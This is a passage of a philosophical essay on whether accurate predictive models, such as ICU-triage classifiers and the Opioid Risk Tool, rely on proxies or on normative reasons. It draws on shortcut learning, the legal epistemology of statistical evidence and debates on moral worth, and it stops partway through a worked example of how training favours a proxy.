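# Proxies and Normative Reasons in Accurate Predictive Models

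## Reasons, proxies and predictive accuracy

A predictive model is a computer program that takes recorded facts about a case and estimates something not yet observed, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a patient will need intensive care. Developers usually build such models by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of past cases. They then judge the model by how often it is right about other cases. Even when a model is highly accurate, its correct answers may depend on the facts that make them correct, or on other facts that merely tend to accompany those facts. This difference belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to act on a model's prediction.

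### One admission to intensive care

When a patient arrives in an emergency department, someone must decide whether to admit her to the intensive care unit (ICU). *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models for triage patients* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) presents models for this decision, built from the records of 189,167 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Four things are easy to confuse here: the facts that make admission right, the features the model receives, the label its developers trained it on, and its recommendation.

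The facts that make admission right concern the patient, the hospital and other patients. Guideline Central's *ICU Admission, Discharge, and Triage Guidelines* lists considerations that include needs only an ICU can meet, the patient's potential to benefit, her prognosis and bed availability. The Saudi Ministry of Health's *Adult ICU Triage Admission and Discharge Criteria* (2024) ties admission strictly to potential benefit. *Resuscitation in Oncology*, a review of emergency care for cancer patients, adds respect for the patient's values and preferences. *Admission to intensive care* explains that when beds run out, hospitals turn some patients away because others stand to benefit more.

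The list of features is much shorter. Liu and colleagues' fullest model uses temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, a pain score, age, sex, medical history and the complaint that brought the patient in. It doesn't include what the patient wants or whether beds are free.

A label is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. Liu and colleagues say they aim to predict who needs the ICU, but their label records who went there (10,042 patients, or 5.3 per cent). In *Applying journey mapping and human-centered design to improve critical care delivery*, staff at an American veterans' hospital said ICU decisions varied with matters unrelated to patients' needs, such as a clinician's preference, and blamed the lack of explicit criteria. A few design workshops at one hospital cannot show how common this is in Boston, but they do show why a record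 of who went to the ICU is a different label from a record of who should have gone.

The recommendation comes last. The model itself returns only a probability, and somebody has to choose the level above which that probability means "admit".

### Reasons and proxies

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action or decision, whether or not it motivates anyone. This wording comes from T. M. Scanlon, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) follows him. If a patient cannot breathe without a ventilator, that fact is a normative reason to admit her. Philosophers call such reasons pro tanto, meaning that each counts to some extent but others can outweigh it. If she has refused ventilation, that is a reason against admitting her.

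A motivating reason is the consideration on which an agent in fact acts. Often it is also a fact that favours the action. But a physician might admit a patient who needs a ventilator, and do so only because she sits on the hospital's board. He then does the right thing for a consideration that does not favour it. Motives are hard to recover from records. *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care*, a study of older COVID-19 patients at three Swedish hospitals, found explicit justifications in 56 per cent of 239 documented decisions. These cited medical benefit, frailty, age and the patient's "grit". In the statistical analysis, however, being 80 or older was the only factor significantly associated with not being admitted to the ICU. Age may have influenced decisions more than the written justifications suggest, though no regression can establish what motivated a particular doctor.

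A right-making feature of a case makes an option correct, while other features may only signal that it is correct. The admission criteria in *Risk prediction of patients with perioperative pneumonia exacerbation* are good candidates for right-making features: the patient needs mechanical ventilation, or she needs a continuous drug infusion to keep her blood pressure up.

A proxy is a feature that correlates with what matters in a decision but is not itself what matters. In Liu and colleagues' data, patients who went on to the ICU had a median pain score of 0 on arrival, while the rest had a median of 3. Being free of pain is not why anyone needs intensive care. A plausible explanation is that many of the sickest patients are too confused or drowsy to report pain. The correlation alone does not show whether a given model uses the score. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) likewise distinguishes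 how accurately a proxy can recover its target from whether the proxy has a causal influence on the model's output. Proxy reliance is this causal influence. A model relies on the pain score if raising that score, with every other entry held fixed, can change its output.

Relying on a proxy does visible damage in conflict cases, where the proxy and the right-making features favour different options. For example, a patient with a severe abdominal infection may be fully alert, in severe pain, and about to need drugs to maintain her blood pressure. Her condition calls for the ICU, but her pain score is similar to those of patients who went to an ordinary ward.

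*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) advises against asking for a model's own motivating reason. It argues that machines generally do not have readily discernible motivations, and that people can fairly demand a normative justification for an automated decision instead. It imagines a transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs that weighs all the accepted factors properly, except that it cuts the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth. Understanding this algorithm gives nobody grounds to trust it. For a model, then, it is more useful to ask which features, if they changed, would change the output than to ask about its motive.

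Many models are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow their route from input to output in terms they understand. Babic and colleagues attribute opacity mostly to a model's architecture or size, and sometimes to trade secrecy. Among Liu and colleagues' models, logistic regression adds up weighted features, so a clinician could check the sum by hand. Gradient boosting combines the results of many small decision trees, and hardly anyone could follow it for a given patient. Liu and colleagues interpreted both with SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. SHAP gives a post hoc explanation, which is produced after the output and may not describe the process behind it.

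Deference, finally, is adopting a recommendation because of its source rather than because of one's own assessment of the reasons. A physician defers if she admits the patient only because the model put the patient's chances at 96 per cent. Lange (2025) uses the word more broadly in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasting a view on which the output replaces the user's own reasons with one on which it is a further reason to weigh alongside them. Only the first is deference in the strict sense, because a physician who weighs the output with her other reasons is still making up her own mind.

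### What a held-out score measures

Liu and colleagues divided their records at random, fitted the models to 80 per cent of them and tested the models on the other 20 per cent. Because the algorithm did not see these held-out cases during fitting, a model cannot score well on them by memorising answers. Plain accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, is a poor measure when the outcome is rare. A rule that sent nobody to the ICU would have been right for almost 95 per cent of these patients. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen ICU patient above a randomly chosen patient who did not go. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Gradient boosting scored 0.81, compared with 0.68 for a model that used only the triage nurse's five-level urgency rating.

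Now take two models, $f$ and $g$, that give the same recommendation for every patient outside a set $C$ of conflict cases. One follows the blood pressure in those cases and the other follows the pain score. For patients drawn from any distribution $D$,

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_D(g)| \le P_D(C).$$

The two models are right or wrong on the same patients outside $C$, so their accuracies can differ by at most the share of patients inside it. A random split gives the held-out cases roughly the same share of conflict cases as the training data. If that share is tiny, the models' scores are nearly equal, and if it is zero, they are identical, however many records the developers hold back. Training can even favour the model that follows the proxy. The same two models may then perform very differently at a hospital that receives many alert patients in severe pain. Such a change between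 the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on, including a change in how features correlate, is called a distribution shift.

Testing a model on later patients is somewhat more demanding. In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026) trained a model of hospital admission on visits from 2008 to 2016 and tested it on visits from 2017 to 2019. This can expose a proxy whose correlation weakened between the two periods, but not one whose correlation held steady.

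Models with similar overall scores can disagree about individuals, as they did in Liu and colleagues' study. Logistic regression, random forest and gradient boosting had AUCs of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.81, but for one patient, chosen by the researchers as an illustration, they gave probabilities of 77, 84 and 96 per cent. With a threshold of 90 per cent, only one of the three would have recommended the ICU. The AUCs could not have shown which model to believe about this patient, though the disagreement does not show that any of them relied on a proxy. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites earlier work which found that a single development process can produce models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently under stress tests, which use cases chosen or altered to probe a weakness. On that view, stress tests should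 determine which model to believe.

Machine-learning researchers usually discuss this as shortcut learning. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition, but that a shortcut is commonly defined, informally, as a feature that yields high accuracy on data like the training data and fails under distribution shift. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the term more exactly by dividing the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the outcome that the core part lacks during training, but when the predictor is used, it adds none once the core part is known. A predictor has learned a shortcut if it relies on the spurious part.

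Both definitions are statistical and describe something that stops working, whereas a proxy in the philosophical sense may never stop working. Even if low pain scores continued to accompany critical illness in every hospital for the next fifty years, the absence of pain would not be what makes intensive care the right choice.

### Correct on the facts, correct on the features

Even a flawless model makes mistakes, because the features do not fully determine the outcome. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make this point precise in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, a paper on how people can challenge automated decisions. Let $y$ be the property the decision maker cares about but cannot observe, here whether the patient would benefit from intensive care. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches $y$, that is, if it admits her exactly when she would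 benefit. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that a patient with measured features $x$ has the property, and let $\tau$ be a threshold. A decision is *epistemically correct* relative to those features if it admits her exactly when $p(x) > \tau$.

The choice of threshold is ethical because it reflects how much risk of each kind of error the decision maker will accept. The Saudi Ministry of Health, for instance, prefers some over-triage to under-triage, which amounts to a low $\tau$. A hospital's actual decision can fail both standards because it relies on an estimate of $p$ rather than the true probability, and on recorded features that may contain mistakes.

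Suppose a patient's features give her a 2 per cent chance of needing the ICU, the hospital sends her to a ward, and that night she bleeds from an ulcer that nobody had reason to suspect. The decision was epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes the same point about people who overrule a model, who may be right to trust their own judgement given the probabilities beforehand and still look wrong afterwards, because the outcome depends partly on chance. Philosophers similarly distinguish what a person ought to do given all the facts from what she ought to do given the facts she knows.

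Epistemic correctness is always relative to a particular set of features, and adding features can overturn it. If the patient shows the physician a signed refusal of ventilation, a recommendation that was correct on the triage data may no longer be correct once the refusal is included. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They prove that a decision maker who uses the true probabilities can expect to make no more normatively incorrect decisions with the extra features than without them.

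They also use disagreement among equally good models to set a lower bound on the chance of error. If seven of ten models from the same development process recommend the ICU for a patient and three recommend the ward, at least three are wrong about her, because one of the two answers is epistemically correct. In general, provided the recorded features are accurate, the chance that a model drawn at random from the process errs about a person is at least the smaller of the two shares.

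"Normatively correct" here means faithful to the principle the decision maker has adopted, whether or not that principle is a good one, and it reduces the guidelines' long list of considerations to a single yes-or-no property. The term is therefore narrower than "favoured by the normative reasons". Epistemic correctness does not depend on whether a model uses proxies or right-making features. If a low pain score raises the probability that a patient needs the ICU, then $p(x)$ ought to reflect it, and a model that ignored the score would estimate less well. So a model can rely on proxies and be epistemically correct about every patient it assesses. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence can itself be a reason to admit someone.

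### Proxies in the inputs and in the label

The pain score is a proxy among the inputs. The label can also be a proxy, which causes a different kind of problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the features a model receives from the context that only the human decision maker has, such as a test result that has just come in. It also distinguishes the outcome people care about, $Y^*$, from the recorded outcome $Y$ that stands in for it. Its examples include the cost of care as a proxy for medical need and re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending. In the ICU case, $Y^*$ is benefit from intensive care and $Y$ is a record of admission.

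A tester can look for an input proxy by changing that one feature and watching the output, but this test cannot reveal a faulty label. A model might depend only on breathing, blood pressure and consciousness and still estimate what the doctors of one Boston hospital would have done, which is the wrong target. The held-out score does not reveal the fault either, because the held-out cases carry the same kind of label. A perfect score would mean perfect agreement with past admissions, including those that depended on a clinician's preference.

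A faulty label can also turn a feature into a useful input proxy. If a hospital's doctors had kept patients over 80 out of the ICU regardless of their prospects, age would help to predict its records. A model trained on those records would tend to give older patients lower estimates, and this would make it more accurate if accuracy meant agreement with the records.

A physician who receives a model's recommendation therefore needs to know, besides the model's score, which features its output depends on and what its label recorded. She also needs some idea of how its errors compare with those she and her colleagues would make, since doctors too rely on age, habit and impressions of grit. She then has to use this information to judge when to defer to the model.

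## Whether a reliable proxy can itself be a reason

A low pain score can be evidence that a patient belongs in the ICU, even though the absence of pain is not why she needs intensive care. If such evidence is a normative reason to admit her, then a model that relies on a reliable proxy does respond to reasons, and the difference between proxies and reasons is smaller than it seemed.

### Reasons as evidence

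Kearns and Star (2009), in *Reasons as Evidence*, hold that a fact is a reason for a person to do something if and only if it is evidence that she ought to do it. They measure the strength of a reason as they would measure the strength of evidence. Let $O$ be the proposition that the physician ought to admit the patient. One reason to admit her, $R_1$, is stronger than another, $R_2$, if

$$P(O \mid R_1) > P(O \mid R_2),$$

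and the two combine into a stronger reason if $O$ is more probable given both than given either alone. Suppose a low pain score raises the probability of $O$ from 5 to 8 per cent, while a collapsing blood pressure raises it to 70. Then both facts are reasons to admit her, and the pain score is merely the weaker one.

Kearns and Star note that people use the word "reason" for grounds of both belief and action, and that a single use can cover both, as when wet ground is a reason to believe that it is raining and to take an umbrella. Since reasons for belief are evidence, they argue, the simplest theory treats reasons for action as evidence too. They also argue that people often work out what they ought to do by considering their reasons, and that it would be a miracle if this worked when those reasons were not evidence about what they ought to do.

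That argument supports the claim that all reasons are evidence. A proxy counts as a reason only if the converse also holds, so that all evidence of what one ought to do is a reason to do it. Kearns and Star argue for the converse too, because they think a reason is simply a fact that can help someone reliably conclude what they ought to do, but this half of their theory is easier to challenge. Suppose a trustworthy newspaper reports that people are starving in Africa. The report is evidence that a reader ought to give money to Oxfam, a charity that works against poverty and famine. But the starvation is what makes giving right, and the report itself seems to be no reason to give, especially if it is false.

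Kearns and Star first reply that good evidence can itself make an act right, so someone who reads the report and gives nothing may act immorally even if the newspaper got it wrong. They also reply that starvation, too, only indicates that people are badly off, since in some remote possible world starving might be pleasant and harmless. If mere indicators cannot be reasons, most of the facts people ordinarily cite as reasons are not reasons either.

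Neither reply settles the matter. A reader who ignores a credible report may deserve blame, but the view that people should act on what they reasonably take their reasons to be explains this equally well. The second reply fails to show that the report is itself a reason, because starvation in the actual world causes the suffering that makes help worth giving, and the report causes none of it. The case for giving would be just as strong if the newspaper withdrew its story while the famine continued, and money given after the famine ended would relieve nobody, even if the newspaper was still reporting it.

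Schneider (2026), in *Reasons as Evidence and the Asymmetry Charge*, raises a different difficulty. Strong evidence that a person ought to do something can mislead her even when she assesses it correctly. Decisive reasons can't mislead in this way, because if her reasons for doing something are decisive, she ought to do it. Schneider's own examples concern belief, but he thinks similar arguments apply to action. Suppose everything in a patient's chart favours admitting her to the ICU, but her signed refusal of intensive care is in another hospital's files. The physician has strong evidence that she ought to admit the patient. That evidence doesn't amount to decisive reasons, because given the refusal, the physician ought not to admit her.

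A defender can answer that "ought" is ambiguous between what she ought to do given her information and what she ought to do given all the facts. In one version of this answer, which Schneider considers, every "ought" is relative to the person's information. But then the proposition about what she ought to do changes whenever she learns something, so she can never collect further evidence about the same proposition. Yet physicians seem to do this when they order another test to find out whether they ought to admit someone.

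Whiting (2017), in *Right in some respects*, proposes an intermediate position, that reasons are evidence of respects in which an act is right, for example that it keeps a promise. A low pain score might qualify, as a sign that the patient is too ill to speak and that admission would treat her. The fact that doctors have usually admitted people from a certain postcode seems less likely to qualify, because it is not evidence of any particular respect in which admission is right.

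The two sides can still agree about when a proxy deserves weight. Kearns and Star discuss a woman who trusts her own decisions and learns that she will do a certain act. This is evidence that she ought to do it, but it hardly seems a reason. They answer that it can be a reason for her only if it is independent of what she already knows, as it would be if she had forgotten her original grounds. By the same standard, a low pain score is useful to a physician when a patient has just arrived, but adds almost nothing once she has measured the patient's breathing and blood pressure and found out why the patient is silent. So if a reliable proxy is a reason, it is a derivative one that loses its force as the facts behind it become known.

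### Agreement, dependence and acting on reasons

To say that a model "tracks" reasons can mean at least three things. The weakest is agreement, where the model recommends what the reasons favour in the cases that actually arise. A stronger one is counterfactual dependence, where the recommendation would have been different if the reasons had favoured something else. The most demanding is acting on the reasons as reasons, as a physician does when she admits a patient because the patient cannot breathe.

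Let $r(c)$ be the option that the reasons favour in case $c$, and let $m(c)$ be the option the model recommends. Agreement requires that $m(c) = r(c)$ for every actual case $c$. Dependence also requires that $m(c') = r(c')$, where $c'$ is the case most like $c$ in which the reasons favour a different option.

A model's recommendations can match what patients need perfectly without depending on what they need. Suppose 200 patients come to a hospital. Twelve live in a nursing home with an influenza outbreak, and all twelve need ventilators. None of the other 188 needs intensive care. A model recommends the ICU for exactly those patients whose address is the nursing home, so it is right all 200 times. No score computed on those patients could reveal that the model would have made the same recommendations if their needs had been different. If one of the twelve, an eighty-year-old man, had had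 only mild influenza, he would have belonged in an ordinary ward, but the model would still have recommended the ICU because of his address. If one of the other 188 had stopped breathing, the model would still have sent her to a ward.

A recommendation that relies on a proxy can still depend on the patient's condition. If a patient's pain score is zero because she is too ill to speak, she would probably have reported some pain if she had been well. Her condition affects the recommendation through the score, much as the level of petrol in a tank affects the needle on the gauge. The address in the nursing-home case has no such connection, since a patient's address doesn't change when his lungs recover. But the connection through the pain score is fragile. It fails for the alert patient in severe pain who is about to need drugs to maintain her blood pressure, and it would fail for everyone if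 nurses began to leave the score blank for patients who cannot answer.

Dependence is also not enough for acting on a reason. A smoke alarm's response depends on smoke, but the alarm does not treat the danger to the people upstairs as a reason to wake them. Similarly, a model's recommendation could change with every relevant change in a patient's breathing without the model acting on her need.

### Evidence about a group and evidence about a case

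Philosophers of law have long asked whether it is acceptable to act on agreement without dependence. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, describes a Mrs Smith who swerves at night to avoid a weaving taxi, hits a parked car and breaks both legs. She could not see the taxi's colour. Six out of ten taxis in town then belonged to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab, so the probability that Red Cab caused the accident is 0.6. A civil court requires only a probability above 0.5, yet most people feel uncomfortable about making Red Cab pay.

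Raising the probability does not remove the discomfort. In another of Thomson's cases, Tice and Simonson each want a third man dead and independently fire at him. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills the man. The probability that it came from Tice's gun is 0.95. In a survey that Thomson cites, more than two-thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 0.95 or lower. Tice is plainly guilty of attempted murder, but convicting him of murder on this evidence still seems wrong.

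Thomson suspects that people want a causal connection between the evidence and the alleged fact, which these cases lack. A witness to whom the taxi looked red would supply one, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked that way. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also supply one, because it would explain why a red taxi caused the accident. Without such a connection, Thomson argues, it is just luck if the verdict is true, and a court should not impose liability by luck. She accepts statistical evidence when there is such a connection. If the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both that difference and the rejection of a particular applicant, so the statistics are evidence about his case.

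This account is permissive when applied to a predictive model. Failing lungs cause low oxygen saturation, so the reading is evidence about this patient in Thomson's sense. But the nursing-home address also qualifies. Living in the home exposed the man to influenza, which put him on a ventilator, so his address helps to explain his need just as the drunken party helps to explain the accident. In another respect, the account is too demanding. Thomson says that the causal connection should guarantee the truth of the verdict, though a court may be more or less sure that it has such a guarantee. Few facts known in an emergency department guarantee anything about the following day, and a predicted 20 per cent chance of needing intensive care is no guarantee. Thomson also concedes that it is very hard to say why individualised evidence should matter, given that it need not make the verdict any more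 probable.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, reject the causal theory of knowledge, under which they classify Thomson's view, and use a counterfactual to explain the discomfort. They compare a witness who is 70 per cent reliable and identifies a bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company with the fact that the company owns 70 per cent of the local buses. The probabilities are equal, but if the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have identified it as a Blue Bus, whereas Blue Bus's market share would have been the same. They call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Sensitivity is dependence applied to beliefs, and beliefs based on market share lack it.

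The same test separates two people who believe they have lost a lottery. One knows only that her chance of winning was one in a million. The other has checked the numbers in a newspaper, and given the possibility of a misprint, her chance of having won is also one in a million. Most people would say only the second knows she has lost. If her ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its numbers.

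For models, sensitivity is a stricter standard than causal connection. The nursing-home address fails it, and long-standing causes of the outcome generally fail it too, because they would usually have been present even if the outcome had not followed. Readings that register the onset of illness, such as blood pressure, do better, because they would probably have been different if the patient had not been about to deteriorate. A model that relies on such readings is closer to the witness case, while one that relies on age or family history is closer to the market-share case.

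It doesn't follow that anyone should prefer the sensitive model, as Enoch and colleagues stress. They ask the reader to choose a criminal justice system for her children to live under. In System A, the courts convict only on evidence that can support knowledge. System B doesn't have this requirement but convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing A would be a kind of fetishism, because what matters to innocent people is whether the court convicts them. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper that looks back on the 2012 article, discusses the charge of knowledge fetishism again at length.

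Enoch and colleagues nevertheless argue that sensitivity matters in practice because it affects incentives, adapting an argument that the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico made about evidence of character. If 98 per cent of the people in a stadium got in without paying, and the courts will convict on that figure alone, someone planning to go in has no reason to buy a ticket, because the courts will convict him either way. The law gives him an incentive to pay only if his conviction depends on whether he does. Similarly, a score that predicts crime from a person's neighbourhood gives him no incentive to obey the law, because obeying it won't lower his score. The argument has little force in the ICU, because patients don't choose whether to develop an infection. On this account, an accurate proxy for critical illness is much less objectionable than an equally accurate proxy for crime.

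Enoch and colleagues admit that incentives do not perfectly match sensitivity. The argument also seems to count against evidence of motive, which courts accept with little worry. And if courts did convict on a person's record, he would have a stronger incentive not to acquire one. Other critics dispute the choice of counterfactual. Michael Pardo argues that courts should look for safety, which a belief has if it could not easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against Pardo and question the value of safety. The nursing-home model does badly on either test, since a resident could easily have had a milder infection.

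Another proposal, from Martin Smith, distinguishes evidence by whether an error based on it would need explaining. If a court relied on market share and the bus turns out not to be a Blue Bus, the error needs no special explanation, because the court expected to be wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the court relied on a witness, her mistake does need explaining. Smith says that evidence of the second kind gives normic support. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) apply this idea to software. They raise problems for systems whose predictions rest on bare statistical evidence, and discuss COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. But they argue that a DNA match produced by software may sometimes count as individualised evidence, so a prediction is not suspect merely because a computer made it.

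The choice between Systems A and B is persuasive partly because it stipulates how accurate each system will be. Users of a real model know only how accurate it was on past cases and must infer how accurate it will be on new ones. In February, once the outbreak is over, the nursing-home model may be wrong about every resident who comes in with a broken wrist. A model that depends on the reasons is more likely to stay accurate when circumstances change, so someone who cares only about accuracy has grounds to care about dependence too. A model without dependence can still be the better choice where circumstances are stable and its measured advantage is large.

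### The Opioid Risk Tool

When a prediction is used against someone, more than its accuracy is at stake. The Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire published in 2005, estimates whether a patient in pain is likely to misuse opioids. Its ten items include age, personal and family history of substance abuse, psychological disorders, and sexual abuse before adolescence. The last item adds three points to a woman's score and nothing to a man's. A total of eight or more means high risk. A thirty-year-old woman who has never misused any drug can score eight: one point for her age, four because a relative misused prescription drugs, and three because someone sexually abused her as a child. A man with the same history gets five, which is moderate risk.

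Lynn Webster, who devised the tool, has said he meant it to help doctors identify patients who might need closer observation, not to deny anyone opioids. Some doctors have nonetheless used it to refuse or withdraw treatment, and some have stopped seeing the patient altogether. They were working during an opioid epidemic, in which annual overdose deaths from opioids in the United States rose from 56,064 in the year ending April 2020 to 75,673 in the year ending April 2021.

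One objection is that childhood abuse may not predict misuse well enough to deserve its points. Another is that the item's errors harm only women. Better data could answer the first, and scoring men in the same way could answer the second. A third objection would remain after both changes, and it draws on an example of Scanlon's in which a city must move hazardous waste that would otherwise poison its water supply. Moving the waste releases dangerous chemicals, so the officials may go ahead only if they fence off the site and warn people to stay indoors. In general, those who impose a burden on some people for the benefit of others should, where possible, give the people burdened a fair chance to avoid it by choosing appropriately. Children can't avoid abuse by choosing appropriately, so no warning could have helped this woman keep her score down.

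If this principle applied to every medical decision, it would rule out too much. Doctors withhold penicillin from people who did not choose to be allergic to it, and hospitals that run out of ICU beds turn away patients who did not choose a poor prognosis. One way to limit the principle is to apply it only to predictions of what a person will do. It would then cover a forecast that a patient will misuse her prescription, but not a forecast that her transplant will fail, which concerns her body. Holding someone else's crime against her when predicting her conduct treats her as untrustworthy because of what another person did.

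Addiction fits neither description neatly, because it involves choices but is also an illness that may kill the patient. To the extent that doctors use the score to protect her from that illness, it resembles an estimate of surgical risk and may properly include facts she did not choose. But the demand for a fair chance applies in full to the extent that they use it to protect other people, or themselves, from a patient they distrust.

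The doctor's response to the score matters as much as the score's prediction. The patient's history could be a good reason for closer follow-up and an offer of psychological support, which burden her little and may help her, but leaving her in severe pain harms her greatly. Kearns and Star can accommodate this difference because, on their theory, a reason is always evidence for a particular act. Evidence that a woman may misuse a drug is not automatically evidence that her doctor ought to refuse it. A proxy can therefore reliably predict an outcome without being a reason to impose the burden someone proposes in response.

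### Whether a machine must act for the right reasons

Even if a model had both agreement and dependence, and nobody used it to impose an unfair burden, it would not act on reasons as a conscientious physician does. Julia Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), argues that an action has moral worth if and only if the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that morally justify it. On this view, a physician who admits a patient only because the patient sits on the hospital's board deserves no moral credit.

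Markovits separates moral worth from reliability. In one of her examples, a fanatical dog-lover risks his life to rescue strangers, but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him at the time. She holds that this does not make his rescue less worthy. So an agent can act on the right reasons without depending on them across nearby situations, and the three relations do not fall into a simple order. Someone choosing whom to send on the next rescue would still want to know that he might abandon it for his dog.

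On this view, a model without motives has no moral worth, but its recommendations may still be right. Moral worth measures the credit an agent deserves, and a patient who gets the right treatment has received what she was owed. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think killing is different. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they suppose for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon could make decisions indistinguishable from a good soldier's, or better. They argue that deploying it would still be objectionable because it could not make those decisions for the right reasons. They compare it to a soldier who obeys every rule of war but fights because he hates the enemy's race, and to a sociopath who is entirely unmoved by moral considerations. Many people would object to sending either man into battle, even if he killed only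 legitimate targets.

The comparison with the sociopath is closer, since a weapon has no hatred. But part of the unease about such a man comes from what he might do when nobody is watching, which is a doubt about dependence. Readers are meant to set that doubt aside in the example, and it isn't clear that they can. We can also look for the right reasons in the people who build and deploy a machine. A commander who chooses the weapon because it spares civilians is acting for a good reason, even though the weapon is not. If the weapon killed far fewer innocent people than human soldiers would, its lack of motives would be a weak reason not to use it.

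Babic and colleagues extend their preference for normative over motivating reasons to all automated decisions. One of their examples is a man who thinks he may have a blood-borne disease and donates blood to get tested, because that is easier than going to his doctor. His motive is understandable, but it doesn't justify donating, since his doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk. Likewise, a patient placed low in the queue by a transplant algorithm needs to hear about need, likely benefit and fairness, which an explanation of how the algorithm works may not include.

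They support this with an analogy from law. An American appeals court usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the judge made legal errors and whether her stated reasons are sound. It does not ask what really led her to her decision. Even if the appeals judges suspect that she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor, they review the opinion she wrote.

The analogy has limits, some of which Babic and colleagues point out. An appeals court reviews a justification that already exists, whereas the patient in the queue is asking to be given one. A model's output comes without a written opinion, so someone else has to supply the reasons afterwards, and a competent person can usually find some for any output that happens to be correct. For the eighty-year-old from the nursing home, a doctor could write an impeccable justification citing his failing lungs,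 although the model had used only his address.

A footnote in their paper makes an exception to the rule about motives for a trial judge who has taken a bribe. The bribe matters even if her opinion is flawless, because she would probably have ruled the same way if the evidence had supported the other side. The same objection applies to an irrelevant feature that determines a model's output. Such a feature also affects every case the model handles, so anyone reviewing the model should be more concerned about hidden influences than a court reviewing a single judgment.

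Two of their own examples support the same conclusion. In one, a queue for kidneys puts fifty older white patients in poor health ahead of fifty young, healthy Black patients. They find this hard to justify, but consider the defence that a random procedure produced the order. That defence, whatever its merits, is available only if the procedure really was random. In the other, a hospital treats the sickest patients first during an influenza outbreak, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The policy may be justified if the white patients are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Nobody can tell whether either justification applies without finding out how the decisions were made.

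Babic and colleagues are right that a machine's outputs can be justified even if the machine has no motives. But a list of good reasons behind past outputs is not enough to justify using a model on thousands of people, because the justification has to cover cases that have not yet arisen. It also matters whether the outputs would have changed if the reasons had, which researchers can investigate by altering the model's inputs. Babic and colleagues also claim that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model without understanding it, but this depends in part on what such investigations find.

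## Why training can favour a proxy over a reason

Training settles whether a model's output will depend on reasons or on proxies, usually without anyone having made that choice. The developer picks a loss, a number that measures how far an output lies from the recorded label. The algorithm then adjusts the model $f$ to make the average loss over the $n$ training cases as small as it can:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

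where $x_i$ stands for the features of case $i$ and $y_i$ for its label. Any feature that helps to predict the label can lower this average, and the formula has no term for whether the feature is what makes the label correct. So a proxy can win because it is the better predictor. It can also win when it is the worse one.

### When the proxy predicts better

Suppose that two outcomes, $Y=+1$ and $Y=-1$, are equally common. A measured reason $R$ points to the right outcome in 90 per cent of cases and a proxy $P$ does so in 95 per cent. Given the outcome, their errors are independent. $R$ may fall short of 100 per cent because the measurement is noisy or because other reasons matter too. If $R$ and $P$ each take the value $+1$ or $-1$, Bayes' theorem gives the log-odds of the positive outcome:

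$$\log\frac{\Pr(Y=+1\mid R,P)}{\Pr(Y=-1\mid R,P)} = R\log\frac{0.90}{0.10} + P\log\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.20\,R + 2.94\,P.$$

The best classifier predicts $+1$ when this sum is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. Since 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the sum always has the same sign as $P$, so the classifier always follows the proxy and is right 95 per cent of the time. $R$ affects only the classifier's confidence. When the two features agree, the odds that their shared answer is correct are 171 to 1, a probability of 99.4 per cent. When they disagree, which happens in 14 per cent of cases, the odds still favour the proxy's answer by 19 to 9, a probability of 68 per cent.

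Now move the classifier to a place where $P$ matches the outcome only half the time and $R$ is as good as before. The classifier goes on following $P$ and scores 50 per cent, while a classifier that used $R$ alone would still score 90. (Someone who can see $R$ for herself has a further choice to make, which belongs with the question of deference.)

Whether dropping the proxy improves accuracy depends on the size of the shift. If the proxy's match rate falls from 95 per cent to 92, following it is still more accurate than following $R$, and dropping it helps only if the rate falls below 90. The result also depends on how fully the developer has measured the reasons. If the developer adds a second reason that is independently right 90 per cent of the time, the two reasons have a combined weight of 4.39, enough to outweigh the proxy whenever they agree. The best classifier then scores about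 98 per cent before the shift and 90 per cent after it.

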